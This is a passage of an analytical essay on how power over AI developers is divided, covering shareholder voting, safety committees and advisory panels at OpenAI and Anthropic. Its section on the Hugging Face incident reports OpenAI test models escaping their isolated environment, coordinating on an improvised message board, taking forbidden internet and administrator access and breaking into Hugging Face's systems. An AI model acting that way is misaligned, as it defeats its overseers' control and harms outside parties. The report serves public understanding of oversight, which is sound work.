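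Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's operating company is below Delaware's threshold but in the range where Zytnick often finds dominance. If shareholders rather than the foundation chose OpenAI's directors, Microsoft's opponents would need about 68% of the other votes to outvote it.

### Founders with more than half the votes

Meta and SpaceX each have a founder who holds a majority of the votes, so their other shareholders are as powerless as Anthropic's. In May 2024, shareholders of Meta, which develops the Llama models, voted on whether the lead independent director could add items to the board's agenda without the consent of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chair. Almost 60% of shareholders outside the company's leadership supported the proposal, according to SHARE, an investor group that helped to file it. The proposal failed because Zuckerberg had about 58% of the votes,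 though only 14% of the economic interest. Even if every other shareholder had supported it, it would have received only about 42% of the votes. Zuckerberg used his votes to keep control of the agenda, which lets him prevent some questions from reaching the board.

Musk has a larger majority at SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, before listing on the stock market in June 2026. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 83.6%, while its *S-1/A#2*, an American filing from the same week, puts it at 82.4%. Either share is enough for him to decide a simple-majority vote alone. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, and Musk owns more than 90% of Class B shares.

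The prospectus figures imply that Musk owns about half of all SpaceX shares, so he would be extremely powerful even with one vote per share. The extra votes on his Class B shares mainly help him keep control if he sells. If Class B shares become ordinary shares when sold, as they do at many companies, he could sell three-quarters of his holding and still have a majority of the votes with the remaining 12% or so of the company's shares.

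Shareholders who cannot win votes can sometimes sue. A Tesla investor with nine shares won a case cancelling Musk's 2018 pay package, although Musk recovered it on appeal. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that SpaceX has restricted this route too. Shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock cannot sue, and those who can must use arbitration instead of a class action. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 3% was worth $45 billion. Musk said in 2025 that he wanted enough control to steer Tesla but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", whereas SpaceX's shareholders cannot remove him.

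### Directors and observers

An investor with few votes may still get a board seat. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, joined Anthropic's board in 2023 after her firm led a funding round. A director who joins this way has one vote, however much their firm has invested. The director owes legal duties to the company, so the investor cannot simply treat the vote as its own.

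We also cannot tell from a director's employer who has the right to fill the seat. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists the private equity investor Antonio Gracias and the Google executive Donald Harrison among SpaceX's directors. If their firms had a contractual right to these seats, the firms could keep a representative on the board against Musk's wishes. Without that right, both men need Musk's votes to be re-elected, which makes them a weaker check on him than their backgrounds suggest.

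Some investors get only a non-voting observer's seat, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023, after Altman returned as chief executive. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the two companies' relationship. Microsoft said the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary, and OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

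Microsoft had no voting power on OpenAI's board, either before or after it gave up its observer seat. But an observer can learn of a plan early and argue against it before the directors vote. On a board of nine, an observer who could always persuade one director would have that director's voting power of 0.273. If the observer persuaded the director a quarter of the time and the director's vote was otherwise random, the observer's power would be about 0.07. The information an observer gets may be more useful than this influence, especially to a company that also sells the developer computing and competes with its products.

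### Consent rights and conditions on funding

Investors can also negotiate a veto, known as a consent right, over particular actions, such as selling the company, amending its charter or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Even an investor with a very small stake can hold one. Rauterberg points out in *The Separation of Voting and Control* that shareholders of private companies routinely change their control rights by contract. In *Contract Rights and Control*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) criticise Delaware's new definition of a controlling shareholder because it depends on the power to elect a majority of the board, even though Delaware law also allows companies to grant extensive control through shareholder agreements.

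OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025 because their existing contracts gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's profits and technology. It also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. As a simple model, suppose that the plan needed approval from the OpenAI board, Microsoft and the attorneys general, counted as one party, and that each of the three was equally likely to say yes or no. The plan would succeed in one of the eight possible combinations of answers. Microsoft's power to prevent action would be 1, but its power to initiate action would be only 1/7, because changing its answer from no to yes would rescue the plan in just one of the seven cases in which it failed.

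SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, instead attached a condition to its money. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Directors could still vote against restructuring, but doing so could cost the company $20 billion. The condition also strengthened Microsoft's position, because Microsoft could now cause that loss by delaying its consent. When OpenAI and Microsoft reached a final agreement in October, Microsoft received its stake of roughly 27%, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much SoftBank's deadline improved these terms for Microsoft.

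SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure by a certain date, but it did not determine the form of the restructuring or let SoftBank choose who would run the company afterwards. In May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors, and SoftBank still completed its investment.

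A condition on funding loses its force once the investor has paid. Before SoftBank paid OpenAI, it could threaten to withhold billions of dollars, but afterwards it had to rely on whatever rights it had obtained in exchange and on OpenAI's need for further funding. A voting share, by contrast, carries a vote for as long as the investor holds it, unless the charter provides otherwise.

### Does dependence make votes secondary?

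Anthropic seems to offer the clearest evidence that investors without votes lack power. Court documents made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of the company but had no votes, board seat or board observer. Amazon, another large investor, has no board seat either. Since the listing, both have held non-voting Class N shares, which gain votes when sold to an outside buyer.

Yet both also supply Anthropic with the computing it needs to train and run its models. American courts have long recognised that such dependence can be a source of control. In cases from 1937 and 1939, the Supreme Court counted financial dependence and contract rights, as well as share ownership, among the sources of influence, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

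A supplier's power can be calculated in the same way as a voter's. Suppose a nine-member board decides by simple majority on projects that also need one supplier's cooperation. Everyone decides independently and is equally likely to say yes or no. The supplier is decisive whenever the board approves a project, so its power is 0.5, almost as much as a bloc of two directors would have if the supplier's cooperation weren't needed. Each director's power falls from 0.273 to 0.137, because the supplier refuses half of the projects the board approves.

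That figure assumes that the company cannot replace the supplier. If it could find another in time in half of the cases, the supplier's power would be 0.25, and if it could always do so, the power would be zero. A developer that buys computing from several companies therefore protects its board's power as well as its operations. Anthropic buys from several on a large scale, although one of them, SpaceX, is now a direct competitor. Their contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

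SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. Three months of payments under that contract total $3.75 billion, compared with SpaceX's revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Musk could hurt Anthropic by withdrawing the computing, but SpaceX would lose one of its largest sources of income. Shareholders who vote against a company's management rarely risk such a loss.

Votes are still the main source of power over who runs a developer. Google's money and chips did not give it a director at Anthropic, and SoftBank's multibillion-dollar investment did not end the foundation's right to appoint directors at OpenAI. Dependence on investors and suppliers matters more when the directors need something new, such as computing for a larger model or money for the next year, because the provider can refuse. A supplier cannot block a decision to delay a release this way, because a delay requires nothing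 from it. But a delay can reduce revenue while the computing bills continue, so even directors whom no investor elected may feel pressure to release.

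## Safety committees and directors who sit on two boards

At OpenAI, a few directors can order a delay to a model's release without the rest of the board. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group, has delegated safety decisions to its Safety and Security Committee, which has five members if nobody has left since the latest appointment. If the committee decides by majority, three of the Foundation's eleven directors can hold back a model.

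Delegating a decision to a committee changes every director's power over it. On a board of eleven with a quota of six, one director has a Penrose-Banzhaf power of 0.246 and a bloc of three has 0.711. If the board delegates a decision to five of its members and accepts the result, each of the five has a power of 0.375, and any three of them voting together have complete control. The six directors left off the committee have no power on that subject.

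### When a committee is divided or uninformed

A company can wait until a majority of its safety committee approves a release, or it can go ahead unless a majority objects. If the committee has five members and all of them vote, both rules give the same result, because one side always has at least three votes. The rules differ when the committee ties, since a tie blocks the release under the first rule and allows it under the second. The table assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to favour or oppose a release.

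| Members on the committee | Power of each member | Chance of release if a majority must approve | Chance of release unless a majority objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.375 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.375 | 50% | 50% |

OpenAI's safety committee had four members in November 2025, so two cautious members could have blocked any release that needed approval, but they would have needed a third to stop a release that would go ahead by default. A fifth member has since joined, so the committee can no longer tie unless someone is absent.

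Letting releases go ahead unless the committee objects also works badly if the committee doesn't know about them. If it hears of only half of all releases in time to act, its members lose half their power, because the other releases go ahead without them. If releases need the committee's approval, its members lose no power this way, and the company has a strong reason to keep them informed. But an overworked committee then holds up harmless models along with dangerous ones.

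OpenAI's published commitments leave it unclear whether its safety committee must approve the company's actions or can only object to them. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised the committee "an effective approval right" over the operating company's actions on safety and security. The same agreement lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, which sounds more like a right to object. The older Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to executives unless the board reverses it. The committee's chair has testified about a "final review" of models, so in practice the company probably waits for the committee.

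### The committee's members and legal authority

OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024 as an advisory body, with Sam Altman as a member. In September 2024 Altman left and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced the change in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Fortune (2024) lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. From then on, the committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

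Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in 2026. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his advisory role he will stand aside from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

At first the committee's authority depended only on the directors who had granted it. Since October 2025 it has also been backed by promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return did not oppose the company's restructuring. The committee must remain part of the foundation, and its chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit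 release", so its members don't have to show that a model has failed one of the company's own tests.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said that OpenAI's deal with California calls for a "pretty active role" for the safety committee (Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). But Kolter, who leads the committee, said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

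The exact extent of that authority is not public. The California agreement refers to a written consent that the foundation's directors signed on September 15, 2024, but quotes only a phrase about "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security practices. OpenAI has not published the consent, the contract that creates the approval right, or how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreement also does not specify how many votes are needed to halt a release, so these calculations assume a majority.

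### Two formal requests for a delay

The best available evidence of how the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he described many times, besides the two formal requests for a delay, when the committee's questions or requests for data before the final review ended up delaying a model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

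The delays are stronger evidence of the committee's power than a record of agreeing with management would be. A committee only needs to request a delay if a release would otherwise go ahead, so it probably changed the timing. The informal delays may have mattered more than the two formal ones, but a list of the committee's votes would not include them. The testimony also weakens an objection by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

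The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee's authority, or that the committee requests only the delays it expects management to accept. Two requests are too few to tell. If management resisted half of all requests, two in a row would still go unopposed a quarter of the time. The testimony also concerns the committee as a whole, so it doesn't show whether its members disagreed.

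### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its investigation and being briefed regularly on new controls. OpenAI also planned to review the results with the committee and with its internal Safety Advisory Group.

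All of this happened after the attack. OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier opportunities to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared software service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

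The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, so the part-time directors above them probably didn't either. It is still unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. In a September 9 letter, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had ever rejected the committee's recommendations.

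The incident also shows a weakness in a right to halt releases. The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release decision would have brought it before the committee. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, so its approval right may extend to tests. If it does, the committee could have reviewed the decision to resume testing on July 7.

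In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a test or training run and who can approve restarting it, but does not mention its safety committee. Leaving the committee out of emergency stops is reasonable. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and five part-time directors could hardly meet that quickly. Restarting is less urgent, so the company could wait for the committee's approval.

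### Nine directors on both boards

When David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of the OpenAI foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026, Kolter was the only one of the foundation's ten directors without a seat on Group's board. Christiano then became the eleventh foundation director and the second without a Group seat. Kolter and Christiano are both non-voting observers at Group's board meetings.

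The other nine directors make up Group's entire board: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez and Vince. OpenAI had said that a second foundation director would leave Group's board, but the foundation added a new director instead, so the number of shared directors did not fall.

Suppose the foundation's board votes by simple majority on replacing a Group director, and Kolter and Christiano vote together. They are decisive when four or five of the nine shared directors vote yes. If the nine vote independently, this happens in 252 of 512 voting patterns, which gives the pair a power of 0.492. The pair has no power if the nine vote as one. The table shows the pair's power when only some of the nine form a bloc.

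| Shared directors who always vote together | Power of Kolter and Christiano as a bloc |
|---|---|
| None | 0.492 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 or more | 0 |

Not For Private Gain counts six shared directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Quora, D'Angelo's company, is a major customer, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund. The other four are Altman, Taylor, Vélez and Vince. If these six voted as a bloc, the remaining five directors would be powerless. But their ties are to different businesses, and a bank that buys OpenAI's models may care more about how reliable the models are than when they are released. There is no public evidence that the six vote together.

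The overlap also makes the foundation a weaker check on Group. If the foundation's board votes on a plan that Group's board has approved, and every shared director votes the same way both times, the foundation can reject the plan only if the nine shared directors split five to four in favor and both Kolter and Christiano vote no. If directors vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the foundation rejects 12% of the plans that Group approves, compared with 50% if none of its eleven directors sat on Group's board.

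If Kolter and Christiano opposed every plan, the foundation would reject 49% of them. The figure would be that high only if Group's directors were often closely divided. If a common opinion swayed the nine, so that every split of their votes was equally likely, the foundation would reject only 20%.

### Loyalty, knowledge and staff

Critics worry that shared directors will favour the company they help to run. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the foundation's power to dismiss Group's directors is almost meaningless. It also notes that the foundation has a right to more shares if Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which could bias even the safety committee towards speed. Separating the boards would not remove this incentive, because the shares would go to the foundation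 whoever its directors were.

The agreements with the attorneys general address the problem of loyalty by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. On those questions, a shared director should have the same aim on both boards. But it is hard to decide which questions those are, because a release date, for example, can be a matter of safety, revenue or both. Shared directors must also take annual training on their duties, but OpenAI Group's compliance chief helps to provide it.

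OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who regularly hear from the company's executives should know which models are coming and which safety measures are practical, while a separate board might find out too late. Kolter's testimony gives this defence some support, because a committee made up mostly of shared directors obtained delays without resistance. But the argument does not require nine of eleven directors to sit on both boards. As an observer, Kolter is entitled to all the information that Group's directors regularly receive, but he does not have a director's duties to Group.

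The three shared directors on the committee, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, can outvote Kolter and Christiano. If the three vote independently, the pair has a power of 0.75 on the committee, compared with 0.492 on the foundation's board. If the three always agree, the pair again has no power.

Directors also need time and help to use the information they receive. Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, the Not For Private Gain report he co-wrote found no public evidence of employees dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. Taylor described it in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said the operating company was the part of OpenAI that ensures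 safety.

The foundation could probably get more help by insisting on it. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, and nine of the eleven people voting would also be directors of OpenAI Group.

The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on employees to bring it problems. In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote an open letter to the committee and other OpenAI bodies, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of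 trust'*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. If that happened, the committee would also learn less.

### Anthropic's committee of two

Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump, according to KSL. If the committee decides by majority vote, both members must agree, so each has a veto.

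One worried member of a two-person committee can stop a release that needs the committee's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the committee objects. Adding a third member would leave each person's power at 0.5 but remove the vetoes.

A divided committee would probably refer the question to the full board of seven. If Narasimhan and Liddell vote there as they did on the committee, their votes cancel out and the other five directors decide by majority. The veto then only moves the decision to a larger group. Four directors, the number the trust elects, could presumably also vote to replace either committee member.

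### Who can overrule the committee

Calculating a power figure for a committee alone means assuming that its decisions are final. OpenAI's committee gets its authority from the foundation's board, which can presumably change the committee's membership. The board must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require the attorney general's consent. The directors granted that authority unanimously in 2024, but Delaware law generally requires unanimity when directors act in writing without a meeting. A majority at a later meeting could therefore probably change it.

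If the committee has five members, the other six of the foundation's eleven directors are a majority and could outvote even a unanimous committee. The table assumes that the board can reverse a halt by simple majority, that committee members vote the same way on the board, and that the other six vote independently.

| Committee's vote to halt a release | Votes needed from the six other directors to reverse it | Chance of reversal |
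|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 34% |
| 4 to 1 | 5 | 11% |
| 5 to 0 | 6 | 2% |

Kolter therefore has good reason to seek unanimity even if three votes are enough. Unanimity protects the committee much less if the six others agree among themselves. If they always vote together and are equally likely to support or oppose a halt, they reverse half of all halts, even when the committee is unanimous.

Replacing the chair is harder than outvoting the committee, because the chair must be a foundation director without a seat on Group's board. Apart from Kolter, only Christiano qualifies. To appoint anyone else, a majority would have to recruit a new foundation director or remove one of the nine from Group's board.

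Investors have less control over the committee than over Group's board. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of Group's shareholders can remove its directors, but shareholders other than the foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 shareholdings, the foundation held 26% of the votes, so removing a director against its wishes would have required about 90% of the rest. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could have prevented this. Removing D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman from Group's board would not remove them from the foundation's committee.

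The attorneys general also constrain the directors. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's consent, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. They would first have to find out what the committee had known and decided.

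## Audit and advisory panels

An audit or advisory panel can only recommend that somebody else hold back a model, whereas three members of OpenAI's safety committee may be able to do so themselves. The panel examines evidence and reports a finding to executives or directors, who can usually ignore it. A subgroup that completely controls such a panel may therefore have almost no effect on what the company does. The subgroup's effect depends on who chooses the panel's members, who writes the question, who supplies the evidence, how the panel reaches its finding, and what the executives or directors do with it.

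### From a finding to a decision

Suppose a panel of five decides by majority whether to recommend a model for release. The chief executive releases 95% of the models the panel recommends and 40% of those it opposes, so a recommendation raises the probability of release by 0.55. If the other four panellists vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the fifth decides the panel's majority with probability 0.375. Switching the fifth panellist's vote then changes the probability of release by 0.375 × 0.55, or about 0.206.

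The same multiplication works for a bloc. Two panellists who always vote together have a power of 0.75 within the panel and 0.413 over the release. Three who vote together control the panel's finding, so their power over the release is 0.55, and adding a fourth would not increase it.

This assumes that the chief executive looks only at the finding. If the panel instead reports its vote count, and each vote against release lowers the probability of release by 11 percentage points, three panellists who vote together can change that probability by only 33 points. Two panellists who oppose them can change it by 22 points, whereas they would have no effect if the panel reported only the majority's view. A minority on an advisory panel therefore has good reason to ask for a published count or a written dissent.

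### When following advice means little

A company may point out that it follows most of its panel's advice. Suppose a panel recommends releasing 80 of 100 models and opposes releasing the other 20.

| What the company does | Findings followed | Change the finding makes to the probability of release |
|---|---|---|
| Releases all 100 | 80% | 0 |
| Releases the 80 recommended models and 10 of the others | 90% | 0.50 |
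| Releases 60 of the recommended models and 5 of the others | 75% | 0.50 |
| Releases only the 80 recommended models | 100% | 1 |

The company that follows 75% of its panel's findings takes more notice of the panel than the company that releases everything, which follows 80% without reading them.

Comparing release rates for models the panel recommends and models it opposes can also mislead, because executives and panellists often see the same evidence. Suppose half of all models are safe, and the panel and the chief executive each judge 90% of models correctly, with independent errors. A chief executive who never reads the panel's findings will still release 82% of the models the panel recommends and 18% of those it opposes. The panel has no influence on these decisions, despite the gap of 64 percentage points.

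Better evidence of a panel's power comes from cases where executives had committed to a plan before the panel reported. But these cases leave out plans that executives dropped because they expected the panel to object.

### Choosing the panellists

Suppose a company draws five panellists at random from 20 eligible employees, six of whom belong to one team. There are 15,504 possible panels. The team has three members on 1,820 of them, four on 210 and five on 6, so it gets a majority with probability 2,036/15,504, or 0.131.

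The team can also be powerful without a majority. The table's last column gives the team's average power over all possible draws if its members always vote together and the other panellists vote independently.

| Panel size | Power of one independent panellist | Chance that the team has a majority | Average power of the team as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 20.2% | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 13.1% | 0.541 |
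| 7 | 0.313 | 7.8% | 0.618 |
| 9 | 0.273 | 3.8% | 0.682 |

A team is less likely to hold a majority on a larger panel, but it has more power on average. This is because the team is more likely to get its usual 30% of the seats, and 30% voting together has a lot of power when the other members vote independently. If a common opinion sways the other members, panel size makes little difference. The team's average power is then 0.36 on a panel of three and 0.40 on a panel of nine. A company worried about one team would do better to limit that team's seats than to enlarge the panel.

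These probabilities don't apply if a manager picks the panel, because the manager can give the team three seats or none, or choose outsiders who are known to agree with it. A manager can also influence a random draw through the list of eligible people and the rules for redrawing. Excusing five of the 14 employees outside the team as too busy raises the team's chance of a majority from 13% to 29%. Letting the manager reject one draw and order another raises it from 13% to 25%.

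One panel with a team majority is weak evidence of interference, since chance would produce it about once in eight draws. Three such panels in a row would happen by chance only about once in 440 attempts.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats a board's membership, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company as separate design choices. This separation is useful because a company can give members influence through one choice and limit it through another. For example, it could appoint distinguished critics to a five-member panel but require four members to agree before the panel may issue a warning, which would let any two members block it.

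### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's leadership chooses the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a group of employees who review models' test results. OpenAI set up the group under its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, to bring together expertise from across the company. The framework's April 2025 version did not name the members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. So outsiders could not tell from the document whether one team dominated the group. Members serve one-year terms, which also lets leadership replace a persistent critic without dismissing anyone.

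The group has more control over which questions it considers. Under the 2025 framework, it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers unclear cases. It also judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Members who persuade the group that a model falls below both thresholds can prevent any debate about whether its safeguards are good enough.

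OpenAI wants the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for a company that releases models often, but it means that members who want a long delay must justify it.

The group bases its judgement on a Capabilities Report, which covers the model's test results, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections around it. An employee who decides what goes into these reports can have more effect than a member of the group. Suppose including one alarming result would raise the chance of an unfavourable finding from 20% to 80%, and such a finding lowers the probability of release by 0.55, as before. Leaving the result out raises the probability of release by 0.6 × 0.55, or 0.33, compared with an effect of 0.206 for a voting member on a panel of five. The group can request a deeper investigation or an independent expert's opinion, but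 its members first have to suspect that something is missing.

Employees may be able to tell how often leadership follows the group. OpenAI promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees request a summary of the test results and recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. The framework's list of public disclosures includes the company's reasons for releasing a model but not the group's recommendation.

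GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of such a model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had designated the model without first updating the framework, and was improvising measures such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring. The published record does not show whether the advisory group recommended this course or leadership overruled it, so readers cannot tell what difference the group made.

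The group's legal position is weak too. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not mention the group's responsibility for threat models, thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking that framework's rules, whereas the group's duties rest on the company's own policy. When introducing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) maintained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the group may review the company's determinations, which makes the review optional.

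### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

A panel that only answers a question can still have a large effect if a contract attaches consequences to the answer. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

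Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, verification by the panel would end the two companies' revenue-sharing agreement. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue through 2032 in either case. The companies had opposite interests in the panel's answer, which is a good reason not to let either of them decide the question.

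The panel could reject a declaration of AGI but not make one. If OpenAI was as likely to make one as not, the panel's power over the outcome was 0.5. The announcement did not specify the panel's size, voting rule or method of appointment. On a panel of five that decided by majority, each independent member would have had power of 0.375 × 0.5, or 0.188. If each company had appointed two loyal members and those four had agreed on a fifth, the fifth member would have decided every disputed declaration.

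The definition of AGI could have mattered more than who sat on the panel, because the same model might meet one definition and not another. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report that a 2023 agreement between the two companies tied AGI to profits. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Experts in finance could assess that claim, while the definition in OpenAI's charter requires a judgement about most of the world's valuable work.

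In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The panel's findings therefore no longer affect the payments, even if they are unanimous.

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. However, the April announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research rights, so the panel may still have a role in those rights. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave stronger evidence for Willison's conclusion in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Fried reports that Brockman also said at the briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.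 Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's payments would have depended on the panel's decision.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, is an unusual case because its advisers' vote and the company's next step are both public. In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a limited pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. This plan was broader than the pilot the board had rejected.

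Nine of the twelve members resigned. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so if the same twelve people voted, at least one member who resigned had supported it. That member presumably objected to the broader plan or to how the company had treated the board, not to every use of an armed drone.

The eight members who opposed the pilot fully controlled the board's finding, and a tie would have required two of them to switch sides. That control did not prevent the announcement. Axon paused the project within days, as the resignations became public. The resignations may have contributed, but the plan was also attracting wide criticism, and the company might have paused the project without them.

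### Staff, outsiders and what they are shown

Members of Axon's board could leave without losing their main jobs. Employees on an internal panel have more to lose, because their managers may decide their pay and promotion as well as their place on the panel. But employees know the systems better. They may remember an earlier failure, or know who ran a test and why the result looks odd.

Outsiders are freer than staff to publish an unwelcome finding, but they depend on the company for access. Suppose a model has a serious flaw. A staff panel sees the relevant evidence 95% of the time, recognises the flaw in 90% of those cases, and reports it 60% of the time once it has recognised it. An outside panel sees the evidence 50% of the time, recognises the flaw in 80% of those cases, and reports it 95% of the time once it has recognised it. Overall, the staff panel reports the flaw 51% of the time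 and the outside panel 38%. If the company let the outside panel see the evidence 90% of the time, that panel would report the flaw 68% of the time.

These figures are invented, but they help to compare real arrangements by the step each one improves. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of some of its risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to select lenient ones. But Anthropic writes the reports, so the reviewers start from the company's own account of the evidence.

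The 2026 proposals to place evaluators inside developers would mainly improve access. An evaluator who can inspect systems and talk to engineers every day is more likely to notice when a report omits a test. The evaluator may also come to depend on the engineers' goodwill, particularly if the company can end the arrangement. A legal right to stay would reduce this dependence, but executives could still ignore the findings unless the law also required them to act.

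The American government's review of GPT-6 Astra before release was voluntary, and the reviewers did not give the model official clearance, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could therefore benefit from the government's expertise without giving it a veto. In December 2025, the company had similarly planned to use outside expertise, saying it would form a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams. Working this closely should make advisers better informed but somewhat less independent.

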